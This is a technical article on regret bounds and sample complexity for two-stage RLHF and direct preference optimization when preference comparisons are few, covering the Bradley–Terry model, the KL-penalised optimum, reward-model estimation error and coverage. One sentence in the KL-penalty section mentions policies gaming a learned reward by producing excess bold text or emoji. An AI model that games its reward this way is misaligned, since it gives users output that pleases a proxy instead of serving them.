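# Regret Guarantees for Reward-Based and Direct Alignment Methods When Preference Data Are Limited

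## Preference data, the two routes to a policy, and what regret measures

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers use human judgements to adjust a language model that already writes fluent text. A person reads a prompt and two candidate responses and marks the better one, and the developer trains the model on these comparisons. Most practitioners call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use comparisons because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Collecting them still takes money and labour, and for a specialised task a developer may have only a few hundred or a few thousand.

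Developers can use the comparisons to adjust a language model in two ways. In two-stage RLHF, the developer first fits a reward model, a function that scores responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer fits the language model to the comparisons in a single step. Statisticians study both methods through regret guarantees. A regret guarantee is an upper limit on how much less reward the trained model gets than the best possible model. The limit usually holds with high probability over the random draw of the data.

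### The comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. A dataset of $n$ such comparisons is written $\mathcal D=\{(x_i,y_i^w,y_i^l)\}_{i=1}^n$, where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i^w$ the preferred response and $y_i^l$ the other. The dataset is "offline", meaning that raters supply all the labels before training starts and the developer cannot ask them for more.

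A policy $\pi(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of each response to each prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, normally one that has already learned to imitate human-written answers. The theory mostly assumes that prompts come independently from some distribution $\rho$ and that both responses are independent draws from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that developers would like to reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a model they do not have. In that case, they train a stand-in reference policy to imitate the preferred responses, which reduces but does not remove the mismatch between the reference policy and the model that produced the data.

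To learn from the labels one needs a model of how raters produce them. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each response a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, a number that nobody observes, and assumes

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the rater is equally likely to prefer either one. With a reward gap of 1, the rater prefers the better response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 5, about 99.3% of the time. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), explains the logistic shape by supposing that the rater perceives each reward plus an independent random error and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors have the standard Gumbel distribution, the formula above holds exactly. Nearly all of the guarantees assume that raters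 behave this way, though real raters may not.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding any function of the prompt to $r^*$ leaves every preference probability unchanged, and no amount of data can determine the reward's absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues call rewards that differ in this way equivalent and show that they lead to the same optimal policy under the objective below. Theorists must still pick a normalisation before they can define estimation error. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, require the reward's parameters to sum to zero, whereas Zeng and colleagues fix the reward of one reference response.

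The standard way to fit a reward is maximum likelihood: choose, from a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate rewards, the one under which the observed labels were most probable. Equivalently, minimise the average negative log-likelihood,

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F}\;-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^w)-r(x_i,y_i^l)\big).$$

Much of the theory assumes the reward is $r(x,y)=\omega^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed vector of $d_R$ features and $\omega$ is a weight vector. For a language model, $\phi$ would be the internal representation just before the last layer. Fitting $\omega$ is then an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences $\phi(x_i,y_i^w)-\phi(x_i,y_i^l)$, which is a well-understood problem. Practitioners usually train the whole network, not just the last layer, which is one reason to read the resulting theorems as guides to scaling rather than as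 numerical predictions.

### The KL penalty and its closed-form optimum

With a reward $r$ in hand, the developer wants a policy that earns a lot of it. Simply maximising $r$ is risky, because a fitted reward is trustworthy only for responses resembling those that raters saw. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention policies that please a learned reward by producing too much bold text or too many emoji. The usual safeguard is a penalty on departure from the reference policy:

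$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ concentrates on responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gives. The temperature $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

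This objective has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by folding the reward into the logarithm. Define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Then for a single prompt

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_r(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

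The first term on the right does not involve $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only at $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

To illustrate the effect of $\beta$, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards 1 and 0. The optimal policy gives the better response with probability 0.73 at $\beta=1$ and above 0.9999 at $\beta=0.1$.

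For a real language model, the sum $Z(x)$ runs over every possible text, which makes it infeasible to compute. Two-stage RLHF therefore approaches the optimum by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the fitted reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to increase the score minus the penalty.

### How inverting the optimum gives DPO

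DPO rests on reading the closed form backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting one from the other cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$. Put the difference into the likelihood, with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi_r$, and the DPO loss appears:

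$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^w\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^w\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^l\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^l\mid x_i)}\right).$$

Direct preference optimization minimizes the same maximum-likelihood loss used to fit a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward. Training requires neither a separate reward model nor samples from the policy.

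If the policy class consists of exactly the policies $\pi_r$ for $r$ in $\mathcal F$, the two losses are the same function in different coordinates, so exact optimisation returns the same policy by either route, even on a small dataset, as Kang (2026) observes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data, both routes reach the best achievable value whenever the true reward lies in the reward class and the optimal policy lies in the policy class.

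Any statistical advantage of one route must therefore come from a mismatch between the reward and policy classes, or from extra structure that one of the fits can use. Shi and colleagues write $d_R$ for the number of reward parameters and $d_P$ for the number of policy parameters, and these can differ greatly. In InstructGPT, an early system that OpenAI trained with two-stage RLHF, the reward model had 6 billion parameters and the policy had 175 billion. A developer with few comparisons therefore has reason to care whether they must determine the reward model or the policy.

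### Regret and regularised regret

Let $V(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi}[r^*(x,y)]$ be the expected true reward of a policy, and let $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ be a policy that always gives the best response. The regret of a learned policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=V(\pi_{\text{opt}})-V(\hat\pi).$$

Neither route aims directly at this quantity, since both target the penalised objective. Hence a second yardstick. Take $J_\beta$ with the true reward $r^*$, let $\pi^*_\beta$ be its maximiser, and define the regularised regret $\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi)=J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)$. The identity that produced the closed form also gives, as Kang notes,

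$$\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\rho}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi^*_\beta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Regularised regret is thus a distance to a target that is itself random and deliberately keeps some probability on worse responses.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, track the difference between the two yardsticks explicitly. From the definitions, with each KL term averaged over prompts,

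$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)-\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi)=V(\pi_{\text{opt}})-J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Since $\pi^*_\beta$ maximises $J_\beta$, its value is at least $J_\beta(\pi_{\text{opt}})=V(\pi_{\text{opt}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Substituting,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\le\mathrm{Reg}_\beta(\hat\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

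A matching lower bound holds for regret against $\pi^*_\beta$ instead of $\pi_{\text{opt}}$. The gap between the two benchmarks is of order $\beta$ times a KL divergence, and more data does not remove it while $\beta$ stays fixed.

That gap can be close to the maximum possible regret. Suppose one response has reward 1 and all others have reward 0, the reference policy gives the good response once in a million tries, and $\beta=0.1$. The regularised optimum multiplies the odds of the good response by $e^{1/\beta}$, about 22,000, so it gives that response only about 2% of the time. Its regret is therefore about 0.98, although its regularised regret is zero.

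The distinction between regularised and plain regret also affects how convergence rates should be read. Suppose a theorem bounds regularised regret by $d/(\beta n)$, and write $K$ for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Plain regret is then at most $d/(\beta n)+\beta K$. The temperature $\beta=\sqrt{d/(Kn)}$ minimises this bound, giving $2\sqrt{dK/n}$. The bound on plain regret therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, although the bound on regularised regret shrinks like $1/n$ for fixed $\beta$.

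Kang proposes another criterion, which depends only on the response that the fitted reward ranks first. The criterion's expected value falls exponentially in $n$ if the best response beats every alternative by a fixed margin under every reward in the class. This condition is hard to meet when responses are long texts with near-identical paraphrases. In the supporting lemmas, Kang asserts that the relevant constants are positive but does not give their size, so the result is of little use for any particular small $n$. It still shows that the rate depends strongly on which quantity is measured.

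The word "regret" also has an older meaning, which can cause confusion. In dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly chooses two options and observes which one wins, regret is the sum of losses over all rounds, so poor choices made while learning count. With a fixed dataset, the learner makes no choices during collection, so Kang judges offline learning only by the one-step regret of the final policy. The two quantities are not directly comparable. For the same plug-in method, which treats the fitted reward as if it were true, Kang cites a cumulative regularised regret that grows like $\log T$ over $T$ online rounds, and a one-step regularised regret that falls like $1/n$ for $n$ offline comparisons. Many papers avoid the confusion by calling the one-step quantity the "suboptimality gap".

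### From a bound to a number of comparisons

Solving a regret bound for $n$ gives a sample complexity. If regret is at most $\sqrt{d/n}$ and the developer will tolerate regret of $\varepsilon$, $n\ge d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons suffice. If the bound is $d/n$, $n\ge d/\varepsilon$ comparisons suffice. Halving the tolerated regret quadruples the sufficient number of comparisons in the first case and doubles it in the second.

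Liu and colleagues list 4,096 as the feature dimension $d$ of LLaMA 7B, an open language model from Meta. With that dimension, a regret of 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1 requires about 410,000 comparisons at the slow rate and about 41,000 at the fast rate. Both figures leave out constants, which can be large and are seldom stated in the theorems. Higher confidence requires relatively few extra comparisons. For a policy that scores responses cautiously where data are thin, Zhu and colleagues have a bound of order $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$ that fails with probability at most $\delta$. At $\delta=0.01$, the $\log(1/\delta)$ term adds less than 5 to $d$.

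The rate depends partly on which measure of regret is used. Zhao and colleagues report that earlier analyses of the KL-penalised problem gave $1/\varepsilon^2$, the same order as without a penalty. They obtain $1/\varepsilon$ for regularised regret when $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

### What counts as few

In these bounds, $n$ counts as small only relative to other quantities, of which the most obvious is the number of parameters. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed 1, so a bound of $\sqrt{d/n}$ is uninformative until $n$ exceeds $d$. Liu and colleagues list feature dimensions from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3, counting only the last layer. Nika and colleagues remark that $n<d$ usually holds for large language models.

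A dataset can also be large by that measure and still small relative to the coverage coefficient, which describes how well the data represent the responses that a good policy would give. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, use the single-policy version

$$C^{\pi^*}=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

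where $\pi^*$ is the regularised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$. If the optimum nearly always gives a response that the reference policy gives once in a thousand tries, the coefficient is close to 1,000, and 500 comparisons on that prompt contain the response about once. With rewards between 0 and 1 the closed form caps the coefficient at $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. A stricter requirement takes the largest such ratio over every policy in a class $\Pi$; *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) sets the two definitions side by side.

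Finally, some labels carry little information. If one response beats another by a reward gap of 5, raters choose it 99.3% of the time; at a gap of 6, they choose it 99.8% of the time. In either case, raters would choose the lower-reward response less than once per hundred comparisons on average, so the two gaps are hard to distinguish from a hundred comparisons. The information that a single label carries about the gap $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 for evenly matched responses and 0.0066 at a gap of 5, about 38 times less. In Nika and colleagues' bound for two-stage RLHF, $n$ is multiplied by $S_R^2$, where $S_R$ is a worst-case version of this factor. For reward weights of norm at most 2, $S_R$ is about 0.018, so $n$ comparisons count as roughly $n/3{,}200$ in the bound.

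| Symbol | Quantity | Role in the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Number of comparisons | Regret falls as $1/\sqrt n$ or $1/n$ |
| $\varepsilon,\ \delta$ | Tolerated regret; probability that the guarantee fails | $n$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ or $1/\varepsilon$, but only with $\log(1/\delta)$ |
| $d_R,\ d_P$ | Reward dimension; policy dimension | $d_R$ for two-stage RLHF, $d_P$ for DPO |
| $\log N_{\mathcal R}$ | Log of the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class to a set accuracy | Replaces $d_R$ when rewards are not linear |
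| $\beta$ | Temperature, the weight of the KL penalty (many papers write $\eta=1/\beta$) | Fast rates carry a factor $1/\beta$; the gap between the two regrets carries a factor $\beta$ |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{opt}}\Vert\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Distance from the reference policy to the best policy | Multiplies $\beta$ in the conversion from regularised regret to regret |
| $C^{\pi^*}$ | Single-policy concentrability: largest ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ | Multiplies the amount of data needed |
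| $C^{\Pi}$ | All-policy concentrability: the same ratio, at its largest over every policy in $\Pi$ | At least as large as $C^{\pi^*}$ when $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$, often far larger |
| $D^2$ | Largest squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on one response, divided by their mean squared disagreement under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Coverage measure for general reward classes, used by Zhao and colleagues |
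| $\Lambda_R,\ \Lambda_P$ | Size of the inverse square root of the covariance of feature differences, for reward and policy features | Large when the comparisons leave some feature direction almost unexplored; used by Nika and colleagues |
| $S_R$ | Least information per label, $1/(2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F})$, for reward weights of norm at most $F$ | Shrinks the effective sample to $S_R^2\,n$ |
| $\epsilon_{\text{app}}$ | Largest error of the best reward in the class, when the true reward lies outside it | Adds a term to the two-stage bound that more data cannot remove |

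## How accurately a reward model can be fitted from n comparisons

Two-stage RLHF begins with a regression that estimates, from $n$ labelled pairs, the reward that produced the labels. For linear rewards, where the theory is fairly complete, the squared error is of order $d_R/n$, multiplied by a factor that grows quickly with the size of the reward gaps. This guarantee covers only the kinds of difference that appeared in the labelled pairs. DPO minimises the same loss, so the same argument applies when its implicit reward is linear in its parameters.

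### The bound for linear rewards

Take $r^*(x,y)=\omega^{*\top}\phi(x,y)$, with features of norm at most 1 and weights of norm at most $F$. Two rewards for the same prompt then differ by at most $2F$. Write $u_i$ for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_iu_i^\top,\qquad \|v\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}^2=v^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(v^\top u_i)^2 .$$

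If $v$ is the error in the fitted weights, $\|v\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}$ is the mean squared error of the predicted reward gaps on the pairs in the dataset.

Zhu and colleagues choose $\hat\omega$ by maximum likelihood among weight vectors of norm at most $F$. They prove that, for any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\omega-\omega^*\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\le C\left(\kappa^2\,\frac{d_R+\log(1/\delta)}{n}+\lambda F^2\right),\qquad \kappa=2+e^{2F}+e^{-2F}.$$

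Here $C$ is a universal constant. The number $\lambda$ appears only in the analysis, not in the training loss, and it can be zero when the comparisons cover every direction in which the weights may vary. The printed lemma uses a reward gap of $F$ in the exponents of $\kappa$, but the proof uses the correct gap, $2F$. At $F=5$, this correction raises $\kappa$ from about 150 to about 22,000.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) applies the lemma separately to each of two preference sources that label the same pairs. The analysis does not require the two labels on a pair to be independent.

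### Why the error shrinks like $d_R/n$

The proof compares the noise in the slope of the loss at the true weights with how sharply the loss curves upward around them.

Let $o_i$ be 1 if the rater preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $p_i=\sigma(\omega^{*\top}u_i)$ be the true probability of that preference. The gradient of the average loss $\ell$ at the true weights is

$$\nabla\ell(\omega^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(o_i-p_i)\,u_i .$$

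Each term has mean zero, so the gradient at $\omega^*$ would vanish with unlimited data, but with $n$ comparisons some noise remains. A label has variance at most $1/4$, so if $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is invertible, the gradient's expected squared $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}$-norm is at most $d_R/(4n)$, with each of the $d_R$ feature directions contributing at most $1/(4n)$.

The second derivative of the loss is

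$$\nabla^2\ell(\omega)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(\omega^\top u_i)\big(1-\sigma(\omega^\top u_i)\big)\,u_iu_i^\top\;\succeq\;\frac1\kappa\,\Sigma_{\mathcal D},$$

because $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))=1/(2+e^z+e^{-z})$ and no gap exceeds $2F$. Now let $\Delta=\hat\omega-\omega^*$. The fitted weights have a loss no higher than the true weights, so whatever the loss gains from curvature along $\Delta$, the noisy slope must pay for:

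$$\frac{1}{2\kappa}\|\Delta\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}\le-\nabla\ell(\omega^*)^\top\Delta\le\|\nabla\ell(\omega^*)\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}} .$$

Dividing by $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}$, squaring and taking expectations gives a mean squared error of at most $\kappa^2d_R/n$. The high-probability version replaces the expectation with a concentration inequality. Zhu and colleagues point to a lower-bound argument, similar to one Shah and co-authors gave in 2015 for responses with unrelated rewards, which shows that the order $d_R/n$ is the best possible for any estimator.

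For $d_R=4{,}096$ and reward gaps of at most 2, this bound guarantees a mean squared error of 0.01 once $n$ reaches about 37 million. Without the factor $\kappa^2$, 410,000 comparisons would be enough.

### Only the compared directions are learned

If no pair in the dataset differs along some feature direction $v$, then $v^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}v=0$ and the loss is flat along $v$. For example, if one feature is response length and raters only compared responses of equal length, the labels contain no information about whether raters like long answers, and the fitted weight on length can take any value the norm limit allows. Coverage can also be partial. If $v$ has unit length and $v^\top\Sigma_{\mathcal D}v=0.01$, the bound on the error along $v$ is ten times the bound on $\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}$.

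The same thing happens with a single prompt and a finite list of responses, each with its own separate reward. $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is then the Laplacian of a graph with a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair. Zhu and colleagues note that the bound holds with $\lambda=0$ if the graph is connected. If the graph has two disconnected pieces, no number of labels on the compared pairs can determine how the responses in one piece rank against those in the other.

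When $n\le d_R$ and the vectors $u_i$ are linearly independent, some weight vector ranks every preferred response above its rival. Scaling that vector up pushes the loss towards zero, so the maximum likelihood estimate does not exist without a norm limit. A developer with 4,096 features and 1,000 comparisons should expect this problem. The norm limit $F$ keeps the estimate finite, but the fitted reward scale then depends on $F$ as much as on the labels.

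### The curvature factor

The factor $\kappa(z)=2+e^z+e^{-z}$ is the reciprocal of the information one label carries about a gap of $z$, and it grows like $e^z$ for large gaps.

| Reward gap $z$ | Probability that the better response wins | $\kappa(z)$ | $\kappa(z)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 490 million |

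Taken at face value, the bottom row would make reward modelling hopeless for any task in which some answers are far better than others.

### Whether the exponential cost is real

Part of the $\kappa^2$ factor in the squared-error bound comes from the proof, which combines the largest possible label noise, from evenly matched pairs, with the smallest possible curvature, from the most lopsided pairs. No single comparison has both, because the variance of a label at gap $z$ and the curvature it contributes both equal $1/\kappa(z)$. If every pair had gap $z$, classical large-sample theory would give a squared error of about $\kappa(z)\,d_R/n$, with one power of $\kappa$ instead of two.

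Newer finite-sample work has reduced the dependence on $\kappa$. The error radius is proportional to $\kappa$ in Zhu and colleagues' lemma, but to $\sqrt\kappa$ in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). An analysis that uses the actual second derivative of the loss can avoid even $\sqrt\kappa$ in the error radius, although the factor then returns in the regret bound.

How much of the remaining factor applies depends on which pairs the raters saw. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, analyse standard Gaussian features. Let $B\ge e$ be the norm of the true weights, which in their setting is also the typical size of a gap. They show that the maximum likelihood estimate exists with high probability once $n$ exceeds a constant times $Bd$. Beyond that, its expected log loss exceeds the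 minimum by at most a constant times $d/n$, with no further dependence on $B$, so the exponential factor disappears. With Gaussian gaps of standard deviation 10, about 8% of pairs still have a gap below 1, and those pairs are very informative.

Log loss measures how well the model predicts labels, and a model can do this well without estimating large reward gaps accurately. For the closely related probit model, Chardon and colleagues cite a result by Kuchelmeister and van de Geer that gives separate errors for the direction and length of the weight vector. Up to logarithms, the direction error is of order $\sqrt{d/(Bn)}$ and the length error is of order $B^{3/2}\sqrt{d/n}$. Stronger preferences (larger $B$) therefore make the ranking easier to learn but the scale harder. The KL-penalised policy depends on both direction and scale because it weights responses by $e^{r/\beta}$, while a policy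 that always gives the top-ranked response depends only on the direction.

The exponential dependence returns for less convenient datasets. Suppose every comparison is between a right answer and a wrong one, and raters care only about correctness. Every gap is then large, so nearly every label favors the right answer, and the dataset has no close pairs to calibrate the scale. Chardon and colleagues report that some exponential dependence on $B$ is unavoidable if one assumes only that the features have light tails. They also cite a lower bound showing that, for the worst bounded designs, no estimator that returns a logistic model can reduce its excess loss below order $1/\sqrt n$ until $n$ is exponential in the largest gap.

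Comparing close pairs can estimate a large reward gap more accurately than comparing its two endpoints directly. Estimating a gap of 10 directly from $n$ labels gives a variance of about $22{,}000/n$. If nine intermediate responses divide the gap into ten steps of 1, and each step gets $n/10$ labels, each step's estimate has variance $5.1\times10/n$. Their sum has a variance of about $510/n$, which is about 43 times smaller.

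Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, exploit this effect in online RLHF, where raters label new responses during training. $R_{\max}$ is the width of the reward range. They trace the exponential in earlier online bounds to the conversion

$$\text{error in reward gap}\approx\kappa(z)\times\text{error in preference probability},$$

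and argue that it reflects a real weakness of the algorithms. If the trained policy's responses always meet responses from a weak reference policy, they nearly always win, and the labels say little about how to improve further.

Their algorithm, SE-POPO, keeps replacing the opponent. It trains a policy against a fixed sampler, makes the resulting policy the next sampler, and repeats this about $R_{\max}$ times. Each repetition gains a constant amount of reward. Once a response is no more than 1 better than its opponent, converting from preferences to rewards costs a factor of $20R_{\max}$ instead of an exponential. In total, a regret of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of

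$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

labels, up to logarithms, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rewards and $d$ is the dimension of the preference model.

This settles the theoretical question of whether online learning must have an exponential dependence on $R$, but $R^7$ is still large. Ignoring constants, it exceeds $e^R$ until $R$ reaches about 21. The main theorem also assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, although an appendix relaxes this.

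An experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the mechanism, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a reward model in place of raters. They ran iterative DPO either with both responses drawn from the latest policy or with one of them drawn from the starting model. After the second iteration, the win rates against the starting model were almost equal, at 86.95% and 86.83%. The average reward was higher when both responses came from the latest policy, at −3.35 compared with −4.09.

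None of this applies to a fixed dataset, because the developer cannot collect new comparisons between more closely matched responses. For offline methods, the exponential factor stays in the worst-case bound, and whether it affects the actual error depends on how many pairs in the dataset have similar rewards.

### Rankings of more than two responses

Raters can also rank $K$ responses to the same prompt, as they did for InstructGPT. In the usual model, Plackett–Luce, the rater picks a response as best with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then picks the best of the rest in the same way, and so on. For $K=2$ this is the Bradley–Terry model.

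Zhu and colleagues analyse two ways to fit a reward model to rankings of $K$ responses. One maximises the likelihood of the whole ranking. The other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. Both estimates converge, with squared error of order $d_R/n$, where $n$ is the number of rankings. The bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of $K^4$, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a loose analysis. In large samples the full likelihood has the smaller variance. In their simulations, with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the full likelihood had lower error at $K=4$, and its advantage was greater at $K=9$.

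The split estimator's bound improves with $K$ only through $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$, so it gets no tighter merely because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. This is partly because the analysis is pessimistic, but the 36 pairs are also not independent. A ranking of nine carries at most $\log_2 9!\approx18.5$ bits, about half of what 36 separate labels could. A developer with a small budget should not count each pair in a ranking as a full comparison.

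### From linear rewards to general classes

Maximum likelihood has a guarantee for almost any reward class, provided the true reward belongs to it. *LEASE* (2024), a paper on preference-based learning from fixed datasets, includes a standard version. Let $P_r(i)$ be the probability that reward $r$ assigns to the first response winning comparison $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(P_{\hat r}(i)-P_{r^*}(i)\big)^2\le\frac Cn\,\log\frac{N_{\mathcal R}(1/n)}{\delta}.$$

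The bracketing number $N_{\mathcal R}(\epsilon)$ is the smallest number of pairs of lower and upper functions, with the two functions in each pair within $\epsilon$ of each other, such that every candidate's preference probabilities lie between some pair. For a finite class, it is at most the number of candidates, $|\mathcal R|$, so $\log|\mathcal R|$ replaces $d_R$. For linear rewards with bounded weights and features, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives $\log N_{\mathcal R}(\epsilon)$ of order $d_R\log(1/\epsilon)$, which recovers the linear rate up to a logarithmic factor.

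The inequality bounds the error in preference probabilities and has no curvature factor. Converting it to a bound on reward gaps introduces a factor of $\kappa^2$. Papers that fix the reward range can absorb this factor into a constant, since $\kappa$ never exceeds 5.1 for rewards between 0 and 1. For example, *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), which treats online learning, bounds the summed squared error of the reward gaps over $T$ rounds by $4e\log(N_{\mathcal R}T/\delta)$.

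A bound based on the number of candidate reward models is of little use for neural networks. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, belongs to a class with $\log|\mathcal R|$ of about 67 billion, so the bound is vacuous at any realistic $n$. Zhu and colleagues instead used a local analysis for smooth nonlinear rewards, but their bound has a term that does not shrink as $n$ grows.

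### Deep reward networks

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, drop the assumption that the true reward lies in the fitted class. They assume instead that it is smooth. For each of $A$ possible responses, the reward is a function of an $m$-dimensional input with smoothness $s$, which roughly means that it has $s$ bounded derivatives. Their reward model is a fully connected ReLU network, and its error has two parts:

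- The estimation error comes from having only $n$ labels. For a network with $p$ parameters and depth $D$ it is of order $\sqrt{A\,D\,p/n}$, up to logarithms, so it grows with the network.
- The approximation error is the shortfall of the best network in the class. It falls as the network grows, at a rate governed by $s/m$: smooth functions of few inputs are easy to imitate.

Choosing the depth to balance the two gives a squared reward error, summed over responses and averaged over prompts, of order

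$$\frac{\kappa}{\lambda_2}\left(\sqrt A\;m^{\lfloor s\rfloor+1}(\log n)^2\,n^{-s/(m+2s)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

with some factors in $s$ and the reward range left out. $\lambda_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the comparison graph's Laplacian, and it is zero if the graph is disconnected.

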